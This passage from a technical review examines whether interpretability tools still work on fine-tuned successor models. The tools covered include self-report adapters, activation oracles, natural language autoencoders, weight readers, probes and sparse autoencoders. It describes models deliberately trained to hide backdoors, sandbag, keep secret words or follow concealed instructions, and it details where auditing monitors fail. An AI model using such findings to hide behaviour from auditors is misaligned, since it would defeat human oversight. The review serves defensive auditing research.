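This is the clearest sign that an adapter can fail because of how the weights changed, even when the model's behaviour is the same. The failure is more surprising because this behaviour was probably in the adapter's own training set, although Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm that. Interference between the adapter and a larger weight change would explain it, but they did not measure interference. The effect of the recipe was also inconsistent, so an auditor can't assume that a particular recipe is safe. For a model that tells obvious lies, the hit rate was 8% with the new recipe and 16% with the old one, and for a model that had picked up German nationalist themes, it was 33% with the new recipe and 0% with the old one.

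Their own method trains a separate reporting adapter for each audited model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It had an average hit rate of 66% and roughly halved false reports, to 29% of answers. However, no adapter is reused across models, and auditors often don't have the fine-tuning data.

### Full-parameter training and RLHF

Shenoy and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to make the models on which they trained their adapter. The models they audited were trained with a wider range of methods. The AuditBench models learned their behaviours from example conversations or synthetic documents, then learned to hide them through supervised fine-tuning or KTO, which trains on answers marked as good or bad. The model that exploits reward-model biases was trained on synthetic documents, then on demonstrations, and finally with DPO.

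KTO and DPO learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Shenoy and colleagues describe no audited model that had RLHF with a reward model or full-parameter training after leaving the shared base. All of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models came from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The full-parameter results of Goel and colleagues are the main exception, and they differ in direction between Qwen and Gemma. Developers often change every weight and use reinforcement learning between releases, so these experiments leave out much of the training that models receive in practice.

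### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

In these experiments, researchers had deliberately planted a behaviour in each fine-tune. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways, such as making it more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adapter could report such side effects. They downloaded 213 small adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public library of models. These adapters were for tasks that were not necessarily related to safety.

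The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. For each category, the change in the average score showed whether the fine-tuned model was safer, riskier or about the same. The researchers then trained a self-report adapter to state the direction of the change. For testing, they held out four categories and models from users with no uploads in the training set.

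The accuracies on unseen models, in per cent, were as follows, with a probe for comparison.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard LoRA adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

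The standard adapter was more accurate than the constant answer only on Qwen in familiar categories. A constant answer can score high accuracy when one label dominates, so Yoshida and colleagues also used macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. The standard adapter had a higher macro-F1 than the constant answer in all four columns, for example 60.7 against 26.2 on Qwen in familiar categories. It evidently learned something about the individual models, but too little for an auditor to rely on its answer about any one of them.

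The delta-aware adapter is a proposed improvement on the standard adapter, which computes its correction from a layer's input alone. The delta-aware version receives two inputs, the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tune, and rescales each to a standard size before combining them. On unseen models and categories, it averaged 41.3 across accuracy and macro-F1 scores for both models, against 35.3 for the standard adapter and 36.8 for the probe. In familiar categories, the two adapters scored almost the same, at 52.1 and 51.9.

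Giving an adapter direct access to the weight change therefore seems to help most when the behaviour is unfamiliar. This requires the weight change to be available separately from the base weights, which is easy with an unmerged LoRA. After full-parameter training or merging, an auditor would need the original weights to calculate the change.

### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

More encouraging evidence comes from experiments in which a model learns to explain its behaviour while that behaviour is changing. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The training labels were based on the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed. Training on them also changed some of the model's answers, so some of the labels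 became outdated.

On unseen questions where the model's original and current behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about personal stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this tendency to explain current behaviour, rather than repeat the old explanations, introspective coupling.

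The coupling depended on an extra loss term that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without this term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another experiment, the researchers controlled how often the labels agreed with the model's behaviour at each training step. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed, but not at 60%.

They also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the additional term. This suggests that the explanation draws on the same internal computation as the behaviour. If a self-report adapter worked this way, further training that changed the behaviour would tend to change the report too, and the adapter would not need new labels.

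Guo and colleagues tested a version of this by training the model further on nonsense questions, which taught it new answers but included no explanations. The model correctly explained its behaviour on these questions 90.5% of the time, while a model without the additional training predicted that behaviour only at chance level. The explanations also reflected changes caused by more realistic training data, including real user conversations and ordinary web text.

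However, the additional training ran alongside the explanation training, and both changed the weights of the whole model. Explanation training could therefore keep the self-reports matched to the behaviour as it changed. A frozen adapter receives no further explanation training. The study shows that self-reports can follow changes in behaviour, but not that they continue to do so once explanation training stops.

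### The confessing persona

A self-report adapter might produce correct reports without interpreting weight changes. It could simply put the model into the role of someone who admits to strange behaviour, and the model would then fill in the content from what it already represents about itself, or make something up. Shenoy and colleagues give a partly similar explanation, suggesting that their simplest adapters steer the model into an "introspection mode".

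There is good evidence that a small intervention is enough to make a model report its own behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer raised the rate of correct reports to about 2.4 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 LoRA at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector contains no information about any particular fine-tune, so the specifics of a correct report must come from the model under audit. The many false reports are also consistent with this, since a model pushed to confess will confess to something even when it has nothing to report.

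But the model claimed to sandbag 33.0% of the time when it did and 15.8% of the time when it did not. A model that confessed indiscriminately would have made the claim equally often in both cases. Shenoy and colleagues also trained a variant on yes-or-no questions about whether the model had a given behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. The adapter may well induce a role, but what the model says in that role still depends on its actual behaviour.

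The French-phrase experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the adapter only induces a role. Such an adapter should survive further training fairly well, because it would only have to keep triggering the role and the successor would supply the rest. But the adapter's hit rate fell to 10%, even though the model could still report the behaviour with another adapter. The new recipe may have stopped the adapter from triggering the right role, but the false reports show that it still triggered confessions of some kind. This makes an auditor's job harder, because a successor can keep confessing fluently and in the expected style while describing behaviour it doesn't have.

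### Reading the weight change directly

Goel and colleagues pointed out that an adapter could interfere with the weight change it is meant to describe. One way to avoid this is to give the weight change to another model as input, leaving the audited model unchanged. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them. The researchers trained up to 100,000 LoRAs on small sets of documents, then trained the reading model to answer questions about those documents. It outperformed earlier tools on AuditBench and could sometimes name the kind of request that triggers a backdoor. *Imprint Reader* (2026) also describes in words weight changes it was not trained on, covering both new facts and new behaviours.

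Parameter interference can't affect these readers because they never run inside the audited model. They still depend on the form of the weight change. *LoRAcles* reports that its readers can describe some of what a model learned in full-parameter fine-tuning, but they are prone to false reports and pick up only the most prominent changes. A major update that alters many behaviours at once would therefore be difficult for them.

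*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives an example of how the form of a weight change can make a weight reader fail. A language model read a one-page summary of each weight change and decided whether the change contained a backdoor. In one set of tests, it caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates with no false alarms. In another, it caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, although it caught 41 of them when it compared the models' outputs. The adapters changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, so one of the summary's main tables, which covered a different type of layer, was empty.

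## Experiments with adapters that read another model's activations

Further training of the underlying model changes only the activations that an activation reader takes as input. Researchers have tested two kinds of reader on fine-tuned models. Activation oracles answer an auditor's questions about activations, while natural language autoencoders describe activations without being given a question.

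### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues write each input to the oracle as ordinary text. The text gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the auditor's question. For three activations from layer 18, the input might begin "Layer 18: ? ? ?" and then ask whether the sentiment is positive. The researchers rescale the recorded activations as described earlier and add them at the question marks in layer 1 of the oracle.

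The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation in which a hidden instruction gave the assistant a personality or a constraint, and must answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The second kind consists of yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, for example about whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

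Karvonen and colleagues found that broad training helped. They compared four training mixtures on 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best in ten. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B, adding the prediction task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The oracle was trained on activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the original model, so every result on a fine-tuned model tests whether the oracle can read activations that further training has changed.

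### Results on fine-tuned models

For the secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, each fine-tuned to play Taboo with its own secret word. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data, because very narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unrealistically easy to read. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

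Another test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows instructions hidden in encoded text but never reveals them. The oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used procedures of up to four steps that researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin. They gave the fine-tuned model only a person's name and asked the oracle about the attributes. On the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% when an untrained copy of the model replaced the oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, although the smaller training mixtures did as well as the full one, within the margin of error.

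These results show that a fixed reader can extract something the audited model learned after the reader's training data was collected. They don't show how much the fine-tuning reduced the reader's accuracy. A score of 14% could mean that fine-tuning had made the reader less accurate, that the reader was never very accurate, or that a name alone did not make the model represent the person's favourite food. There is some evidence for the last explanation, since the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly but were close to chance when the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions.

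### Comparison with an oracle trained on the fine-tune

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made the comparison that would distinguish between these explanations. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five secret words. Using the same training questions, they trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned versions.

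The oracle trained on a fine-tuned model scored worst at reading that model, though one would expect it to score best. The scores below, in per cent, are for models that were fine-tuned only on secret-word data and were willing to give hints.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Exact word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Fine-tune with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
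| Fine-tune with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

At a late layer of the oracles trained on fine-tunes, a linear probe could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, even though the oracles' outputs ranked it poorly. Removing an oracle's LoRA changes from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answer. The word an oracle missed depended on its own training rather than on the model being audited. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

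A likely reason is that all the oracle's training activations contained a trace of the secret, but the secret was never the answer to a question, so training rewarded the oracle for ignoring the trace. Shenoy and colleagues similarly found that self-report adapters rarely reported a behaviour that every model in their training set shared.

If the original oracle names the word 94% of the time on these models, staleness can have lowered its accuracy by at most six percentage points. This result covers only one model family and five words, and the fine-tuning data included no ordinary chat. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the secret, so staleness could have had a larger effect there.

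The result also makes refitting a weaker control for oracles than for linear probes. A refitted linear probe usually gives a fair idea of what a probe could still detect, but a refitted oracle can miss what the latest training added, so its failure would not show that the information is gone. An auditor who replaces the oracle after every update may do worse than one who also keeps the old one.

### Natural language autoencoders

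An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question, because it describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes a few short passages about the activation. The reconstructor estimates the activation from those passages, using only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

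Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the underlying text. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives more reward for those that let the reconstructor get closer to it, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions. If h is the activation, ĥ the estimate and h̄ the average activation, the reconstruction score is

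1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E averages over many activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finished autoencoders for Claude models reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one audit, early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language well before the model used it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

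Training the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, which is a good reason to reuse an autoencoder on later versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw "good transfer" between fine-tunes of the same model, but did not study it carefully. Their most demanding audit did not test transfer, because they started the autoencoder from the weights of the audited model itself, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of a reward model.

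### The October 2026 transfer study

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, all trained on the chat versions, and applied them unchanged to fine-tunes of those models. Each model had 20 secret-word fine-tunes, made with LoRA.

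The researchers measured reconstruction on ten neutral prompts, such as "The train departs from platform four at nine o'clock", and ten in-domain prompts meant to make the model reveal its secret. They took activations from four positions in each prompt.

They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation. If h is the original model's activation and h′ is the fine-tune's activation at the same token of the same prompt, the activation shift is

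‖h′ − h‖² / E‖h₀ − h̄₀‖²

Here h₀ stands for the original model's activations on neutral prompts and h̄₀ for their average. All activations have the same length after rescaling, so changes in length do not affect the measure. A shift of 0 means the activation has not moved, and a shift of 1 means it has moved about as far as a typical neutral activation lies from the average. The reconstruction score uses the same denominator for the original model and all its fine-tunes.

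The table gives the median shift and the average change in reconstruction score for the secret-word models.

| Model | Shift, neutral | Score change, neutral | Shift, in-domain | Score change, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

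Fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on in-domain prompts as on neutral ones. An auditor who checked an old reader only on neutral text would therefore miss most of the change. On Llama, the loss on neutral prompts was 0.075, about a quarter of the loss on in-domain prompts. The old reader did significantly worse on both kinds of prompt for all 20 Llama fine-tunes, but on neither kind for any of the Gemma fine-tunes.

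The improvement on Qwen is surprising, but it may be partly due to how the score is calculated. Suppose a fine-tuned model's activations vary only half as much around their own average as the original's do. Because the score's denominator stays the same, a reader that always returned the new average would score 0.5 while revealing nothing about individual prompts. If narrow fine-tuning makes activations more alike in this way, a higher score doesn't mean the autoencoder reads them better.

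Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested five more fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. The score did not change significantly for three models trained with LoRA to give harmful advice, or for one given a single round of LoRA preference training to sound more human. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had gone through continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, followed by new instruction tuning. Its score fell so far that the original autoencoder was no longer usable.

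Qwen2.5-Coder and the model that the autoencoder was trained on both descend from the Qwen2.5 base model but were instruction-tuned separately, so Qwen2.5-Coder is not strictly a successor. The result still shows that sharing a base model isn't enough for the autoencoder to stay valid. The study includes no model between these extremes, such as one with a few billion tokens of continued pretraining or a full round of reinforcement learning, so the effect of that much training is unknown.

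### Why activation shift does not predict the loss

Gemma-3-27B had a large in-domain shift of 0.516, but its score fell by only 0.045, while Llama had a shift of 0.720 and its score fell by 0.309. Across individual activations, the correlation between shift and score change was −0.74 for Llama, −0.32 and −0.26 for the two Gemma models, and 0.05 for Qwen. Llama's score fell by 0.28 for each unit of shift, and Gemma-3-27B's by 0.08. At Gemma-3-27B's rate, Llama's in-domain shift would have lowered its score by only about 0.06. So Llama's activations shifted further, and its autoencoder was also more sensitive to shift.

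Shift measures how far activations move but not in which direction. An autoencoder doesn't depend on a single direction, as a linear probe does, but it can still handle some regions of activation space better than others. A fine-tune that makes a model treat every prompt as a guessing game might move activations a long way, but towards a region covered by the verbaliser's training on ordinary conversations about games. A smaller shift into a region that the original model never used could impair the autoencoder more.

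The quality of the original autoencoder may also matter. Reconstruction scores for the original models rise with model size, so Llama's autoencoder started with a higher score and could drop further. Even after the drop, it reconstructed the Llama fine-tunes about as well as Qwen's autoencoder reconstructed the original Qwen. Without an autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned Llama models, the loss caused by staleness can't be separated from the loss caused by activations that are harder to describe.

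Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before reusing an autoencoder, which only requires running both models on the same prompts. A large shift on Llama would have been a useful warning. But a cut-off that suits Llama would be wrong for Gemma or Qwen, so an auditor would have to calibrate it on other fine-tunes of the same model.

### Good reconstruction and true statements

As Dingeto's test suggested, even a steady score wouldn't show that the descriptions of a successor are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction score rose during training while the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly constant. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

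Descriptions can become less useful even as the reconstruction score improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. On every test, the descriptions improved during the first 100 steps. After that, they became worse at revealing which technique the model used for a maths problem and when a passage was written, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help to rebuild the activation displace details an auditor would want.

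A verbaliser can also produce true statements when reconstruction has worsened. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four released verbalisers to 12 secret-word models, three for each original model. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. This range includes the models based on Llama-3.3-70B, the family with the largest fall in reconstruction score.

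Some of the misses may come from reading the wrong layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but on six secret-word models it named the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these models. Further training can put new information in layers that a fixed adapter does not read, and the reconstruction score for its usual layer would not reflect this.

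A reader's statements can also be true but too vague or incidental to help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the readers the difference between fine-tuned and original activations for the three models trained to give harmful medical, financial and extreme sports advice. A language model agent then used the readers' output to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder and 3.18 with an activation oracle. It averaged 1.80 when it could only question the original and fine-tuned models, and 3.55 with a method that needs no trained reader.

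The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent tended to treat the genre as the main finding. Further training on activation differences can make an autoencoder better at naming secret words, but the auditor is then no longer using the original, fixed autoencoder.

### Recovering the text or answering from prior knowledge

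Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a reader can score well without revealing anything about the audited model's internal processing. The reader may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, or it may answer from its own knowledge, since it is also a language model.

As a control, an ordinary copy of the model was given the input text and the same question, but not the audited model's activations. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a trained reader for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64%, and so did the copy. For Ministral-8B, the reader averaged 61% and the copy 68%. Tests of this kind can't show that a reader does more than recover the input text.

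Li and colleagues then showed that the activations hold enough information to reconstruct the input text and answer questions from it. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations of all its tokens, and gave the reconstruction to Llama. Llama's answers were about as accurate as the reader's on most of the question sets.

To test for prior knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. The reader identified the country of origin 72% of the time when the facts matched what one might guess from the names, 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and 0% when they also invented the countries. They also taught the reader facts that the audited model had not been trained on. A faithful reader should not have reported these facts from the model's activations, but it did so in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute.

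This matters particularly for successors because the information stored in a fixed reader comes from the earlier checkpoint. If the reader's output is based on that information when the activations are hard to read, it will describe the successor as though the further training had never happened. The answer may be fluent and may well have been correct for the old model, so the auditor has no obvious reason to doubt it.

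### Replies to the objection

The best evidence so far that a verbaliser reads more than the prompt text comes from a control that keeps the text the same and changes only the audited model. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to three models built from the same original model, each with its own secret word. The prompts contained none of the secret words, and the analysis covered only positions in the shared text. A model's own secret appeared in the verbaliser's descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Because the text and the verbaliser were the same for all three models, the difference must come from the activations and not from text recovery or the verbaliser's prior knowledge.

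To address this objection, Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the facts in their biography test so that the oracle couldn't infer them from the names. The 14% accuracy on open models is evidence that an oracle can extract new knowledge, but not that it does so reliably.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Descriptions that only recovered the text would not have produced this advantage. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model might not need the activations for such questions.

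Better training can also discourage text recovery. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the audited model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but possibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old conversational questions with these raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310. With other changes, such as training on the model's own output and reading five neighbouring layers, the score reached 0.435.

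Bauer and colleagues also found that some reports of weak performance came from how researchers had scored the answers. When they asked the original oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But the oracle tended to answer "No" to everything. When they scored it by the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead, AUC was 0.83. The oracle could therefore rank cases well even though its default threshold was useless, which also happens with probes.

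False statements remained common even with the improved training. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On secret-word models, a single reply was correct 46.6% of the time. With the agreement rule, 94.3% of accepted answers were correct, but the oracle's replies met the rule in only 19.4% of cases. The rule is therefore useful for confirming that a successor has learned something, but much less useful for ruling it out.

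Reading activations may also do little to help an auditor predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing had a language model agent read a transcript and estimate whether a claim about the audited model's behaviour under changed conditions was true. The agent could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They report that none of these tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done given a different prompt.

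## Probes and feature dictionaries moved to released successors

In the previous experiments, researchers made most of the fine-tuned models themselves, usually to plant one secret or habit. Developers train public chat and reasoning models much more heavily and for commercial reasons, so these models are closer to what an auditor will face. Most of the inspection tools that researchers have moved from base models to these successors are linear probes and feature dictionaries.

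### A probe for harmful requests

Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each of the four base models mentioned earlier, then applied it unchanged to that model's chat version and distilled reasoning version. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. Tsatsos then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. The probe's input was the activation at one layer, averaged over the last eight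 tokens of the prompt.

Tsatsos also computed a "safety direction" for each model, the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The share kept is the old probe's separation d′ on the successor, divided by that of a probe refitted on the successor. The predicted share is the cosine of the rotation, which assumes that safe and unsafe activations each spread equally in all directions.

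| Successor | Rotation | AUC, old probe on base | AUC, old probe on successor | AUC, refitted probe | Share kept | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% | 91% |
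| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% | 96% |

The safety direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Like Qwen2.5-14B's chat version, every successor separated the two classes more cleanly than its base model did, and the old probe captured only part of that separation. The old probe therefore got no worse in any important way, though refitting it would have raised its AUC by 0.006 to 0.033.

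The estimates are not precise to three decimal places. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.045 to +0.039, and it is probably too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training prompts. The better evidence is that the result was consistent across all four families and held on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts not used to train the probes. On OR-Bench, the old probe's AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.053 for the chat versions and changed by −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled ones.

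### Rotation is a poor warning sign

On the distilled models, the probe kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, which would not affect the score. However, the uncertainty for each family is 10 to 19 percentage points, and only the Qwen2.5-Math result is clearly above its prediction. On the chat versions, the probe kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

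The angle also failed to predict which of two probes would lose more separation. In the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the direction turned by 35° and the probe kept 98% of its separation, while in the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the direction turned by 17° and the probe kept 88%. An auditor who could refit only one of these probes, and chose the one with the larger angle, would have picked the one that needed it less.

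Tsatsos tested whether distillation had specifically changed how the models represent harmfulness by building 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups in half in different ways. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction turned slightly more than every group-split direction in three model families and slightly less than every one in the fourth. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in all four. A turn of about 30° therefore seems to be a general effect of this distillation rather than a change specific to how the models represent harm.

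### Words and thresholds

A probe that mostly detects alarming vocabulary should transfer easily to an updated model, whatever has happened to the model's concept of harm, because the old and new models receive the same words. Tsatsos tested this possibility with a classifier that used only the prompt's text, counting short sequences of characters. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 that the probes achieved on the base models.

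On OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. Llama's probe scored lowest of the probes, only 0.03 above the text classifier. Its AUC on these prompts rose by 0.042 after distillation, but because its lead over the text classifier was so small, the rise is weak evidence that anything beyond sensitivity to wording carried over.

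The false alarms described earlier came from these prompts and became more common after distillation. An auditor could correct for the increase by choosing a new threshold on the successor, but this would not remove the false alarms the probe already raised on the base model.

The new threshold has to be set on suitable prompts. Tsatsos set the threshold for each base model's probe to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the models had not changed. So even if an auditor recalibrates the threshold on the old test set after each update, it can still be badly wrong for the requests users send.

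### Probes for refused answers and for truth

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They gave the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. They then fitted a linear probe on the activations to predict the number the base model gave when asked directly.

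Next they applied the probe to the chat version's activations and compared its predictions with the numbers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals. For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted these numbers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. The base model's probe sometimes did much worse, especially for political figures and invented names. In many of these cases the chat model's own probe also did badly, so staleness was not the main problem.

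The measure was the correlation between predicted and actual answers, which, like AUC, would not reveal a uniform shift in the predictions. A poor result could also mean either that the activations had changed or that the chat model gave different answers from its parent.

Probes for truth transferred more consistently. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used six sets of true and false statements, training probes on five and testing them on the sixth, with each set held out in turn. When they moved probes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its chat version, accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probes. On a separate supervised fine-tune of the same base, the moved probes were never more than 0.4 points less accurate than that model's own.

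### Moving sparse autoencoders

The dictionaries belong to sparse autoencoders, the readers that McCann tested across random seeds. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Wz + b

where each column of W is the direction of one feature. Researchers label a feature, for example "Python programming", by looking at the texts on which it is active. Training a dictionary is expensive, so people would like to keep using it after the model changes.

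In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a base model's feature dictionary still works on the chat version, using three small model families. They replaced the activations at one middle layer of a chat model with a dictionary's reconstructions, then measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. A score of 0% means the replacement did as much damage as setting the activations to zero, and 100% means it did none. On Mistral-7B's chat version, the base model's dictionary scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%.

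This test is lenient, because erasing a whole layer does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. The base dictionary explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own dictionary. Kissane and colleagues also excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text and at line breaks. The dictionaries reconstructed these badly on the other model, but brief extra training on the chat model's activations fixed this.

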